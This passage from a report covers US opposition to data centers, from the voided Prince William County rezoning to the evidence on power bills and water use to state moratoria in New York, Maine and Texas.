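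By then the county had already failed to advertise the hearing properly, a mistake that would undo the vote. State law required two newspaper advertisements at least six days apart, and a county ordinance required the hearing to be at least five days after the second. The county planned to advertise in The Washington Post on 28 November and 5 December. The board's clerk emailed the advertisement but did not confirm it by the next afternoon, as the newspaper required. The county missed the first date and ran advertisements on 2, 5 and 9 December instead. The first two were too close together, and the third came only three days before the hearing. Residents also couldn't read the proposed ordinances until 7 December.

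At the start of the hearing, the board met in private to discuss "probable litigation". Supervisor Robert Weir then moved to postpone until the county had given proper notice, but his motion failed 5–3.

Two groups of landowners sued. In October 2024 a county judge dismissed the case brought by Katy Burke and nine others, reasoning that the newspaper was at fault. The Oak Valley Homeowners Association and 11 landowners brought the other case. After a five-day trial, Judge Kimberly Irving found that the clerk was at fault and voided the rezonings in August 2025. The Court of Appeals unanimously agreed with Irving on 31 March 2026.

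The appeals court treated the three rezonings separately, so the plaintiffs needed someone with a valid complaint about each. For the southern one they had only Stephanie Chartrand, whose property is 986 feet away, and that was enough. The court also held that residents could enforce the advertising rules even if they had known about the hearing and spoken at it. Virginia courts will therefore void a rezoning over a badly timed advertisement, but not because the board ignored what residents said. Most of the Oak Valley plaintiffs had lost an earlier case arguing that state law required the board to "listen to and consider" public comments before its 2022 vote.

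Prince William County had spent more than $1.7 million on legal fees, according to Quartz (2026). Its board voted unanimously on 14 April not to appeal (Boleman, *Prince William County data center rezoning is void ab initio*, 2026). Compass withdrew that month, partly because of a dispute in the state government over data center tax breaks. QTS, owned by the investment firm Blackstone, gave up on the Digital Gateway project on 2 July, according to Reuters' *Blackstone’s QTS terminates Digital Gateway data center project in Virginia* (2026).

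An unanswered email led to the ruling that stopped a project worth tens of billions of dollars. But the ruling left the county's amended plan in place, and a board that still wanted the data centers could have advertised correctly and voted again. Betsy Merritt of the National Trust for Historic Preservation said that voters had by then removed the project's supporters from the board and that public opposition was what killed it. Merritt was on the winning side, but the board's later votes are consistent with her account. On 7 July 2026 it unanimously rejected another data center plan of nearly 2,000 acres, according to WTOP News' *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans* (2026). The lawsuit gave the opponents more than two years, during which local politics changed.

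### How the tactics spread

Virginia's local campaigns joined forces early, in 2023, when the Coalition to Protect Prince William County and several larger organizations, including the Sierra Club, founded the Virginia Data Center Reform Coalition. An organizer from the Prince William group said opponents needed "a clearinghouse for all the information", according to Route Fifty's *Report highlights community pushback stalling $64 billion in data center development nationwide* (2025). By early 2025 the coalition included 41 organizations. The larger ones had staff and money for lawsuits, which neighborhood groups formed to fight a single project rarely have.

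The Southern Environmental Law Center's guide turned this experience into instructions for residents of other states. It tells them to get the application from the planning office, set up a Facebook group, research the company's earlier projects and learn the rules on public notice. It also recommends filling the hearing room with people in matching shirts, because officials find it hard to vote against a united crowd of constituents. Andy Cvengros, who helps lead the data center business at the real estate firm JLL, told Fortune (2026) that opponents had gone door to door, handed out shirts or put up yard signs in seven or eight recent deals.

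Petitions were common but small. Data Center Watch had found just over 23 of them by early 2025, with about 31,000 signatures in all. They probably did more to help organizers find supporters than to change officials' minds.

Elections had a more direct effect. In June 2023 voters in Cascade Locks, Oregon, recalled two port officials who had supported a $100 million data center, and the new board canceled it the next month. In Warrenton, Virginia, more than 500 people came to a council meeting about an Amazon data center, and nearly 130 spoke against it, including the actor Robert Duvall. By November 2024 every council member who had backed the project had lost their seat. A local group had also filed three lawsuits, and a court ordered a delay of at least a year. The Oregon recall happened the same year the Virginia coalition formed, so opponents in different states evidently developed some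 of these methods independently.

Other communities changed their rules. In Peculiar, Missouri, the group Don't Dump Data in Peculiar fought a $1.5 billion proposal, and in October 2024 the town removed data centers from its zoning code. Local governments elsewhere adopted temporary moratoria on new approvals while officials decided what rules they wanted. Loudoun County, which has the most data centers in Virginia, moved away from automatic by-right approval, according to Route Fifty's *Virginia built the digital capital of the world. Can governance keep pace?* (2026). That change doesn't block any project by itself, but it lets residents object at a hearing and makes officials cast votes that could lose them their seats.

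Politicians from both parties opposed data centers. Data Center Watch looked at districts with large projects under consideration and found that 55% of the politicians who had publicly opposed them were Republicans and 45% were Democrats. These figures don't show that Republicans are more hostile to data centers, since most of the big projects are in Republican states. Republicans tended to object to tax breaks and Democrats to environmental damage, while both worried about strain on the power grid. Many residents, whatever their party, didn't want a huge industrial building next door.

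### What Data Center Watch counted

Most national figures on this opposition come from Data Center Watch. Its parent, 10a Labs, is a consulting firm that monitors activists and officials to help clients assess political risks to large projects, and it also sells detailed versions of its reports. The firm therefore benefits commercially when the risk looks serious, which is a reason to check its method but not to dismiss its numbers.

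The first report covers the 28 states where Amazon, Google, Meta or Microsoft had projects of more than 50 MW in planning or development. According to Exponent (2025), an engineering consultancy, the researchers searched local news, government filings, petitions and social media, using both language models and human analysts. A project counts as blocked if officials deny it a permit or the developer withdraws it in response to opposition. It counts as delayed if opposition, a lawsuit or a long regulatory review has disrupted its schedule but the developer is still seeking approval. The definition of an opposition group is broad enough to include groups that fight power lines or power plants.

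| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Opposition groups |
|---|---|---|
| About two years to March 2025 | $18 billion blocked, $46 billion delayed | 142 in 24 states |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $98 billion (20 projects) | 188 nationwide |
| All of 2025 | About $156 billion | Hundreds, in 42 states |

The figures for the later periods come from Data Center Watch's *125% Surge in Data Center Opposition* and *Data center opposition has consolidated*. The second also gives $152 billion for 2025, without explaining the difference. The periods overlap, so adding the three rows would count some projects twice.

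The first report lists all 16 of its projects, and a few of them account for most of the dollar totals. The developer Tract's $14 billion plan in Arizona makes up more than three quarters of the blocked amount, and the $24.7 billion Digital Gateway makes up more than half of the delayed amount. Nine of the 16 projects were in Virginia, so the opposition was not yet much of a national movement.

"Delayed" also covers very different outcomes. The Digital Gateway eventually failed, but a data center in Santa Clara, California, was delayed only five months before the city council approved it. The tracker counted both at full value, using the property's $79 million purchase price for Santa Clara. Three other projects added nothing to the total because their developers hadn't disclosed a value. Data Center Watch itself warns against blaming every delay on opposition alone, since grid capacity and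 market conditions also hold projects up.

Data Center Watch reported that 66% of protested projects were blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025, which is 20 of the 30 that local groups were targeting. The figure excludes projects that nobody protested. If $98 billion of the year's $156 billion in blocked or delayed projects fell in that quarter, the other nine months account for only about $58 billion. By these figures, the value peaked in the spring, although Data Center Watch calls the second half of the year a turning point. The number of local groups, by contrast, grew steadily. It reached 396 by the end of the year and more than doubled in the next three months, according to Fortune (2026).

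None of these totals measures how much computing capacity the country lost. Three months after withdrawing its Arizona plan, Tract announced a similar project in the same area with the support of a local mayor. A developer that withdrew a proposal for a 195,000-square-foot data center near Richmond, Virginia, later proposed one a third of the size on the same site. John Dinsdale of Synergy Research Group, which tracks the industry, told Northern Virginia Magazine that local opposition and limited power supply were pushing investment inland, toward Texas and the Midwest.

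## What data centers do to American power bills, water and local budgets

Residents who fought data centers at county hearings complained most often about higher power bills, scarce water, noise, and tax breaks for rich companies. Researchers have studied power bills most closely. They disagree about the effect of data centers, largely because a big new customer can raise or lower other customers' bills, depending on how much spare capacity the grid has.

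### How a new customer changes a household's bill

A household's power bill includes the cost of electricity, the cost of the wires that deliver it and, in some regions, a separate charge for keeping power plants available. A data center can raise all three.

Grid operators run the cheapest power plants first, and the most expensive plant they need at a given moment sets the wholesale price for all of them. A data center that runs day and night makes operators use more expensive plants, so everyone buying power at that moment pays more. The increase is steep only when few plants are idle. It also depends on location, because congested transmission lines can keep cheap power from reaching the data center. At points on California's grid where a first data center opened, congestion added $2.30 per megawatt-hour (MWh) to the local price in the first year, according to Energy Analytics' *Don't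 blame the data centers*.

The charge for availability comes from a capacity market, an auction in which a grid operator pays plants in advance to be ready when needed. The operator forecasts demand, normally three years ahead, and buys enough capacity to cover it. All winning plants receive the same price per megawatt, so a few extra megawatts of forecast demand can raise the price of all the capacity the operator buys.

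New wires and plants also add to power bills. A utility that builds a substation for a data center usually adds the cost, plus a regulated profit, to its general rates. Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School explains in Harvard Magazine's *How AI Could Be Raising Your Energy Bill* (2025) that utilities have long spread such costs over everyone because wider access to electricity was in the public interest. This practice is harder to defend when the new customer is one of the world's richest companies. The costs are also hard to trace because federal regulators oversee charges for high-voltage lines, while state commissions set household rates.

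But a new customer also shares the cost of existing lines and plants. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh), or 10 cents of fixed cost per kWh. A 100 MW data center running at 70% of capacity buys another 613 million kWh, which lowers the fixed cost to 9.4 cents per kWh. If serving it requires more than about $61 million a year in new lines and plants, though, everyone's rate goes up. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) argue more generally in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* that rates fall whenever a new customer costs less to serve per kWh than the average rate customers already pay.

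### What PJM's July auction cost a household

PJM Interconnection, the largest American grid operator, serves more than 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, DC. In July 2026, PJM (2026) announced that its capacity auction for the year beginning June 2028 had set a price of $325 per megawatt per day, the most that federal regulators allowed. At that price, 138,318 MW costs $16.4 billion for the year.

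Joseph Bowring, who heads PJM's independent market monitor, attributes $6.3 billion of this cost, or 38%, to data centers, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). Over the last four auctions, data centers account for $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion total. In its published analyses, the monitor calculates such figures by comparing each auction's results with an estimate of what they would have been without the large new loads.

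The capacity price in Washington rose from $49.49 to $269.92 in June 2025. The DC Office of the People's Counsel (2025), which represents the city's utility customers, estimated that this would add $10 a month, or 9%, to the average home's bill. That implies the average home pays for about 1.5 kilowatts of capacity. The table applies that amount to other capacity prices. The last is the price that July's auction would have reached without the price cap, as reported in Power Magazine's *PJM's 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Falls Short of Reliability Standard*.

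| Delivery year | Price per MW per day | Monthly cost of 1.5 kW |
|---|---|---|
| 2024/25, Washington area | $49.49 | $2.26 |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $12.32 |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $14.83 |
| 2028/29, without the cap | $554.72 | $25.31 |

If data centers account for 38% of the 2028/29 price, they cost this household about $5.60 a month. Most of the increase came in 2025, and the bill won't suddenly rise by that amount in June 2028 because the price is slightly lower than in the previous auction.

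The monitor's figures for 2026 point to a similar amount. From January to July, data centers added $10.48 per MWh to PJM's wholesale costs through the capacity market alone, according to Utility Dive (2026). That is about a cent per kWh, so a home with average American use of 29 kWh a day would pay roughly $9 more a month. The Washington home pays less mainly because it uses about two thirds as much electricity. Some customers pay less than either figure because their utilities own power plants or have long-term contracts and don't buy all their capacity at the auction price.

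Data centers have such a large effect on these auctions because higher prices bring in almost no new supply. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, cites figures from the monitor showing that large new loads raised the cost of the 2026/27 auction by 82.1% but the capacity purchased by only 0.7%. Most of the extra money went to owners of existing plants. A data center can open in two or three years, while new gas projects in PJM have taken an average of 7.4 years just to get from application to connection agreement. July's auction secured only 525 MW of new or upgraded generation and fell 6,831 MW short of PJM's reliability target.

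Customers are also paying for data centers that don't exist yet and may never open. In November 2026, the monitor and state ratepayer advocates asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it had removed data centers from the demand forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). The forecasts have been too low in some zones and too high in others. In the summer of 2025, large new loads were 12% above forecast in Dominion's Virginia zone and 14% above in Commonwealth Edison's zone around Chicago, but in three other zones the forecast additions never appeared.

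Some analysts put more of the blame on PJM. In *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) rebuild PJM's model for deciding how much capacity to buy and estimate that the model's errors cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells energy data to clients. Even if they are right about the model, data centers could still have caused much of the increase, because a bad purchasing rule makes each added megawatt of demand more expensive.

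### What the studies found

Average American electricity prices roughly kept pace with inflation from 2019 to 2024, according to a Columbia University literature review, *The effects of load growth on electricity prices in the United States*. They rose faster than inflation in 2025, for reasons that varied by region and included more than growing demand.

Watten and colleagues report the result most favorable to the industry. Using data on American states from 2015 to 2024, they estimate that each 10% increase in data center capacity lowered household rates by about 0.4%. Capacity in the average customer's state grew by 160% between 2019 and 2024, which they estimate lowered rates by 6%.

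A simple comparison of states could mislead, because developers may choose places where they expect power to stay cheap. Watten and colleagues therefore predicted each state's data center growth from the miles of interstate highway that a 1947 federal plan assigned to it. This method works only if the plan affected power prices solely through data centers, once population and economic output are held equal. That seems a strong assumption, since highways also shaped where factories and suburbs went. The plan is also a rather weak predictor of data center growth, although their main result holds up under a test designed for weak predictors. Two of the three researchers work at EPRI, a research institute funded by electric utilities.

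Meeks, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Growth?*, found an effect in the opposite direction over a largely overlapping period. They linked data center openings from 2010 to 2024 with utilities' prices and investments, and found that an opening raised household rates by 2.1% and average rates by 2.7%. At investor-owned utilities, which earn a regulated return on what they build, average rates rose 5.6%. The effect was smaller where existing equipment came into fuller use, as the fixed-cost argument predicts, so the two papers are closer on the mechanism than on the overall result.

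Neither is strong evidence about the present. Latitude Media's *Studies say data centers don't raise rates* points out about the EPRI work that the grid still had spare capacity at the end of 2024 and gas was cheap. PJM's customers began paying the much higher capacity price in June 2025. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, paid for *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a review of 11 studies by the consultancy E3, which discloses the funding. The review describes states where rates rose most while demand fell, but it acknowledges that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which found similar results everywhere else, did not find them in PJM.

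*Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026), a study by economists at the Dallas Fed and the University of California, Davis, estimates how much data centers have raised wholesale electricity prices. The economists built an hourly model of 3,368 coal, gas and oil generating units and calculated which ones would run if data centers used no electricity. They found that data centers had already raised wholesale prices by 2% to 6% nationally. In the region that includes northern Virginia, the increase was about $5 per MWh, or more than 10%. In Texas it was usually less than $1 per MWh, probably because developers there had built so many new power plants. By 2028 the national increase could reach 20% with moderate data center construction. It could reach 50% if companies build every data center they have proposed and run them all constantly, but that is very unlikely.

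The model keeps other sources of supply fixed when it removes the data centers. Without data centers to serve, some plants might never have been built or might have closed, so the true long-run effect could be smaller.

Electricity in Texas may not stay cheap. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) modeled what would happen if all 371 data center projects announced in the state, totaling 38.9 GW, were running by 2030. In the main case, household electricity costs from May to October rose by 1.64 cents per kWh, or about $14 a month at average American use. Wholesale prices accounted for 68% of the increase, and charges for new transmission lines accounted for the rest. Under the weather of other recent years, the modeled increase ranged from 1.28 to 2.26 cents per kWh.

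Many of those projects will probably never open, but canceling some would not shrink the increase in households' power prices by the same proportion. With only a quarter of the announced load, the wholesale part of the increase was still 0.67 cents, compared with 1.12 cents for all of it. Zhou and colleagues found a larger reduction when developers could build gas plants next to the data centers, which cut the total increase from 1.64 cents to 0.92.

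Forecasts for Virginia vary just as widely. *Data centers make easy targets for rising energy bills*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, says that a predicted 25% price rise is the top of a range whose middle estimate is 7%. JLARC projected in 2024 that a typical household served by Dominion would pay $14 to $37 more a month by 2040, after inflation.

Data centers probably had at most a small effect on most Americans' power bills before 2025, and may have lowered some of them. In PJM, they now cost many households about $5 to $10 a month through the capacity market alone. Residents there are right to blame data centers for part of their higher bills, even if the nearest one is in another state.

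### Making the companies pay

On 4 March 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price increases caused by their data centers. President Trump said data centers "need some PR help", according to Grist's *Data centers are straining the grid* (2026).

Bowring says that companies can't keep this promise under PJM's current rules, because data centers and households buy capacity in the same auction at the same price. He wants data centers to contract for their own power plants. For those that can't, PJM would hold a separate auction and sign 15-year contracts. The credit rating agency Moody's notes that other American power markets already require large new users to sign direct supply contracts that cover the cost of new plants, according to Fortune (2026).

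PJM instead proposed a special "backstop" auction to fill the shortfall. Its success depends on states acting to shield ordinary customers from the cost, according to *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (Howland, 2026). PJM has also proposed that large new users either bring new capacity or accept that the grid will cut their supply first in a shortage. A New Jersey law lets data centers meet such an obligation by paying other customers to use less at critical times. Lahvis and colleagues cite a Johns Hopkins study which found that connecting new loads on interruptible terms, rather than guaranteeing them all full service, would lower PJM's total system costs by $15 billion to $16 billion a year.

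States have more control over the rates that utilities charge large customers. In July 2025, Ohio regulators approved a special rate for new data centers served by AEP Ohio. These customers must pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. In November 2025, Virginia regulators approved a similar rate for Dominion's largest customers. Starting in 2027, they must pay for at least 85% of the transmission and distribution capacity they reserve and 60% of the generation capacity.

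Such minimums protect other customers if a data center closes early or never fills up, and they discourage speculative requests. After Ohio adopted its rule, the data center load waiting to connect to AEP Ohio fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW. The drop helped the utility plan, because it no longer had to consider building for projects that weren't serious, but it doesn't show that anyone's bill went down.

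A special rate also recovers only what the utility spends, so a data center that pays for every wire and substation it needs can still push up wholesale and capacity prices for everyone else. In the Texas model, wires account for less than a third of the increase in household costs, but that increase grew from 1.64 to 1.87 cents per kWh when data centers paid no share of general transmission charges. E3 (2026) argues in another paper that data centers can ease pressure on rates under the right system conditions and rate structures. Where power plants are scarce, as in PJM, the rate structure isn't enough, and data center companies would also have to add supply or cut their demand at peak times.

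### Gas turbines and noise

Installing gas turbines on site is often the quickest way for a company to supply its own power. This helps distant ratepayers but puts a power plant next to the people who live nearby. At the first Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, the AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, began running turbines before it had an air permit for them. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which fought the project, counted as many as 35 turbines in aerial photographs in 2025. That July, the county health department issued a permit for 15. Turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, and unlike backup generators, they may run all day.

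Data centers also make noise. The constant hum JLARC found near Virginia data centers is well below the roughly 70 decibels at which constant sound can damage hearing. Builders can reduce it with quieter fans, walls and more distance from neighbors, so noise is a good reason to regulate where and how companies build, but a weak reason to oppose data centers everywhere.

### Water on the site and at the power plant

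Many data centers cool themselves by evaporating water. Each liter evaporated removes about two thirds of a kilowatt-hour of heat, so a site that gives off 100 MW of heat and relies entirely on evaporation would lose about 3.6 million liters (950,000 gallons) a day, as much as some 3,200 American households use.

Most sites use far less water, because they rely on evaporation only in hot weather or hardly at all. JLARC found that most data centers in Virginia used no more water than a large office building, although a few used much more. Companies often advertise "closed-loop" cooling, but the term can be misleading, because the liquid that flows past the chips may circulate for years while a separate cooling tower evaporates water every day.

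The power plants that supply data centers also use water, mostly for cooling. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that in 2023 American data centers consumed about 17 billion gallons on site and were responsible for another 211 billion through the electricity they used. This indirect use is spread across many rivers and reservoirs, often far from the data centers, and would shrink if more of the power came from wind and solar, which need almost no water.

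Nationally, 17 billion gallons a year is only about 0.1% of what public water systems withdraw, but a data center can use a large share of a small town's supply. In The Dalles, Oregon, Google's data centers used 355 million gallons in 2021, more than a quarter of the city's water. Officials there went to court to keep a newspaper from seeing the figures. Whether a data center's water use is harmful depends on the local source, the season and the size of the utility, so residents need numbers for the specific site.

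Dry cooling avoids most of this water use. Fans blow outdoor air over coils full of hot liquid, much like a car radiator, and nothing evaporates. But air alone can't cool the liquid below the outdoor temperature, so on hot days the site may also have to run air-conditioning compressors, which use a lot of electricity just when the grid is most strained. A town that insists on dry cooling may therefore save its own water but slightly raise everyone's capacity costs.

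Switching from evaporative to dry cooling usually saves water overall, even if it raises electricity use. The Berkeley figures imply that power plants use about 4.5 liters of water per kWh. If dry cooling raised a site's electricity use by 10%, power plants would need an extra 0.45 liters for each kWh of computing, but a site that had relied entirely on evaporation would save about 1.5 liters. For a site that had evaporated very little, the switch could increase total water use.

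### Property taxes, jobs and exemptions

County officials have good reason to want data centers, because every year they can tax buildings and servers worth billions of dollars without adding students to the county's schools. JLARC found that data centers supplied from less than 1% to 31% of local revenue in five Virginia localities with established data center industries. Without that money, residents of the localities at the high end would face higher taxes or fewer services. But those localities' revenue will drop if companies stop replacing their servers, which lose value quickly.

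Most data center jobs are in construction. According to JLARC, about 1,500 people may work on a typical Virginia data center at the height of building. Once it opens, a center of 250,000 square feet employs about 50, half of them contractors. Nationally, Goldman Sachs estimates that construction jobs tied to data centers are 319,000 above trend, as Fortune reported in December 2026. Crews move on when a building is finished, so a town can't count on keeping these jobs.

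The effect on the national economy is also modest for a boom of this size. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that building data centers has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effects of the accompanying rise in the stock market. The gain is small because companies spend most of the money on imports. Little of the gain is likely to reach the county that hosts a data center.

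States give up large sums to attract these projects. Texas has a sales tax exemption like Virginia's, and Good Jobs First, a group that tracks business subsidies, puts the exemption's projected cost at $3.3 billion. The cost can continue long after construction because companies replace their servers every few years and buy the new ones tax-free.

An exemption may pay for itself if the company would otherwise have built in another state, but it loses the state money if the company would have come anyway. The evidence suggests that both happen. Kay and colleagues cite research by Gargano and Giacoletti, which found that state incentives change where companies build and invest but don't bring a matching increase in local technology jobs. States that compete for data centers may just be taking projects from one another.

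A county can make a large net gain from a data center's property tax while the state loses sales tax that would have paid for services elsewhere. Microsoft has pledged not to seek property tax breaks, according to AEI. That would help the counties where it builds, but it would not affect the sales tax exemptions in Virginia and Texas.

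## American opposition reaches the states, January to October 2026

In the first three months of 2026, opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 data center projects worth about $130 billion, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). The tracker had counted about $156 billion in blocked or delayed projects for all of 2025. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of December to 833 in 49 states at the end of March, according to Stan's *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (2026). That headline is too strong, because some of the 75 projects were only delayed.

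State legislatures took up the issue in the same months. Lawmakers filed more than 300 data center bills in the first six weeks of the year, and members of both parties proposed statewide moratoria in 14 states. A statewide moratorium is a bigger threat to developers than a lost county vote because it can stop projects in every county, whereas a developer that loses in one county can try another.

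Towns and counties began to act before any developer had applied. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) lists several cases from the summer. Santa Fe County, New Mexico, paused new construction for 18 months while it wrote land-use rules. Independence County, Arkansas, adopted a moratorium through 2031 because of its limited water supply, although no company had proposed a specific project there. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data center in nearby Hermantown, Minnesota. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium after developers approached neighboring communities.

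Superior and Harpersville were reacting to proposals in neighboring communities, which suggests how moratoria can spread. When one town adopts a moratorium, developers look at the towns around it, which gives those towns a reason to adopt their own. Trackers may never record this effect, because companies that are deterred don't propose projects that could later be counted as canceled.

### Maine's veto

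Maine nearly became the first state with a moratorium on data centers. Its legislature passed one in the spring, but Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed it. Mills objected that it would have blocked a proposed data center in a town that had struggled since its mill closed, according to *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

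Data Center Watch says instead that Maine came "within one House vote" of a ban. The bill can't have failed by one vote, because the governor could veto it only after the legislature had passed it. The tracker's report covers January to March, so the phrase may mean that the bill still had to pass one more House vote when the quarter ended.

Mills's objection concerned one project in one town. A former mill town may gain more from a data center than a prosperous suburb would, since it needs a new taxpayer and may have industrial land to spare. But the data center would probably not replace the mill's jobs, because few people work at a data center after construction ends.

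### New York's order

On 14 July 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul, also a Democrat, signed Executive Order No. 62, the first statewide moratorium on large data centers. The order is narrower, and may last longer, than the yearlong ban on construction described in Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026).

It directs New York's Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) to stop deciding applications for discretionary permits, which officials can refuse after weighing a project's effects. The pause covers new data centers and expansions. It doesn't apply to permits from local governments, so a project that needs only local approval can go ahead, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). Few large projects may be able to use that route if New York resembles Virginia, where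 data centers usually need a state air permit for their diesel generators.

The order applies to any data center that uses, or could use, at least 50 MW. That figure includes all the power used on the site, and equals roughly 36 to 42 MW of IT capacity by Epoch AI's usual conversion. The threshold exempts most traditional data centers but covers the big AI campuses. Developers have complained that it is too low.

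The pause lasts until the Department of Public Service, which oversees utilities, finishes a generic environmental impact statement. This type of study covers a whole class of projects instead of a single one. Hochul has said it will take about a year, but the order sets no deadline, so the pause could end before July 2027 or run well past it without a vote to extend it. The study must cover energy, water, air quality, noise and the effects on disadvantaged communities, and the department must hold a public hearing, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026).

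New York's pause exempts data centers used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research. MeriTalk's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year* says the exemption covers quantum computing, biomedical research and Empire AI, the state's research computing consortium. New York can therefore keep building AI computing for its universities while pausing commercial AI data centers.

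**Projects affected.** The pause exempts projects whose applications the DEC had declared complete before 14 July. The order affects developer TeraWulf's plans for a data center in Lansing, near Cornell University, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Hochul Signs Moratorium on Data Center Permitting* (2026).

The order cites nearly 12 GW of requests from data centers waiting to connect to New York's grid in May 2026, more than 8 GW of which arrived in 2025. Bisnow puts the state's development pipeline at only $10 billion, much of it in early planning. At Epoch AI's rate of $38 billion per gigawatt, $10 billion would pay for about 0.26 GW of IT capacity. Even if Bisnow's figure excludes servers and networking, the largest part of the cost, it would cover only about 0.8 GW. Most of the 12 GW therefore seems to have no announced investment.

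New York was also an easier place for a moratorium than Virginia or Texas would have been. It has more than 130 data centers, but the largest companies had mostly built elsewhere, partly because New York has the second-highest commercial electricity rate in North America. Hochul was running for reelection when many voters were angry about their utility bills. Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate, opposed the moratorium and wanted local governments to be free to make their own deals with technology companies.

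Some other parts of the order could matter longer than the pause. One directs the utility department to consider ways to protect other customers from the cost of serving data centers, possibly through a New York Grid Acceleration Fund. Data centers might have to pay for grid upgrades in advance, use less power when the grid is strained, help pay for new clean energy and contribute to an insurance pool. The pool could cover the cost of lines a utility builds for data centers that close early or never open.

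The order also gave the state's development agency 60 days to write a voluntary guide for towns that negotiate with developers over local benefits, such as child care, infrastructure and union jobs. In September, Hochul announced further requirements for developers and operators to disclose information and report incidents, according to *Hochul Adds New Restrictions to Data Center Development in New York* (Hallum, 2026). The governor also wants to repeal the state's sales tax exemptions for data centers, which would require legislation.

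### The bill Hochul didn't wait for

Six weeks before the order, the legislature passed a stricter moratorium, the Responsible Data Center Development Act. The vote on 4 June was 44–16 in the Senate and 102–39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Hochul's office called the bill complex and said it needed more work. An executive order let the governor act at once and choose the terms.

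| | Hochul's order | The legislature's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Pause starts at | 50 MW | 20 MW |
| Length of pause | Until the state finishes its study | One year |
| Projects spared | DEC had declared the application complete before 14 July | Construction had begun by the day the law takes effect |
| Renewable energy and labor rules | No binding rules | Apply from 5 MW |
| Benefits for host communities | A guide for negotiations | Large data centers must fund local programs |
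| Public hearings | One process for the statewide study | Also a hearing on each large project |

The order and the bill would favor different existing projects. A developer that has complete paperwork but has not started building can continue under the order but would have to stop under the bill. One that has started building but still needs another state permit could be held up under the order but continue under the bill.

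The bill would also create separate electricity and water rates for large data centers. Before a hearing, residents would receive a notice listing the project's expected energy and water use, wastewater and tax incentives. Neighbors of projects elsewhere have often had to find this information themselves. Facilities Dive reported that some of the bill's requirements would apply to data centers already operating, which the order does not affect.

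By early December, Hochul had neither signed nor vetoed the bill. New York's legislature can hold a bill for months after passing it, and Bisnow reported in July that it had not yet sent her this one. Foley & Lardner described the bill in August as already on her desk, but *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026) reported that it was still on its way on 2 December. State Senator Kristen Gonzalez spoke at a rally that day, and many upstate residents and environmental groups wanted Hochul to sign.

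The law firm Hodgson Russ, in *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S.*, expected a veto by the end of the year. The bill passed both houses with more than the two thirds of all members needed to override a veto, which is 42 senators and 100 Assembly members. But many of those votes came from Hochul's own party, and lawmakers who supported the bill won't necessarily vote to override her.

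Until Hochul and the legislature settle this, developers can't safely plan around the 50 MW threshold. A company could design a 45 MW data center to avoid the order, then find that a compromise had lowered the threshold to 20 MW.

### Texas and Congress

By early August, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, had ordered a statewide pause on grid connections and an audit of data center projects. Texas had been one of the industry's favorite places to build, and companies had announced 38.9 GW of projects there, more than three times the capacity requested in New York's queue. Abbott's order could therefore affect far more computing than Hochul's.

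The two governors also intervened at different stages of development. New York's order delays the environmental permits a developer needs before building. The other governor's pause on grid connections can also affect a company that has its permits and has begun construction. The pause should matter less to a site that generates all its own power, and may encourage more companies to install gas turbines.

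The Texas audit could help even the industry. Developers often request more power than they will use, or request it in several places before choosing one, and utilities can't easily tell which requests are serious. Ohio's minimum charges cut AEP Ohio's queue by more than half. If the audit removes a similar share of requests in Texas, the state's official pipeline will shrink by many gigawatts, but most of the data centers removed would never have been built.

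Despite the pause, the city council of Jefferson, in east Texas, unanimously passed a resolution against data center development on 10 August, citing possible effects on utilities, public safety and the local economy.

In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York have proposed a national moratorium on new data centers. Bisnow's *'Playing Catch-Up'* reported their support for a ban. Their bill has not become law. A developer that New York turns away can build in Ohio or Pennsylvania, which keeps the computing in the United States, but under a national moratorium it would have to wait or build abroad.

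### Three trackers, three totals

Several organizations count the projects that local opposition has stopped. Their totals for 2026 differ by a factor of two or more, mostly because they count different things.

| Tracker | Period in 2026 | Projects | Announced value | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January–March | 75 | About $130 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Data Center Watch | April–June | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed |
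| Heatmap Pro | January–September | Not given | At least $260 billion | Canceled after sustained local opposition |
| Heatmap Pro | July–September | Not given | About $130 billion | Canceled after sustained local opposition |
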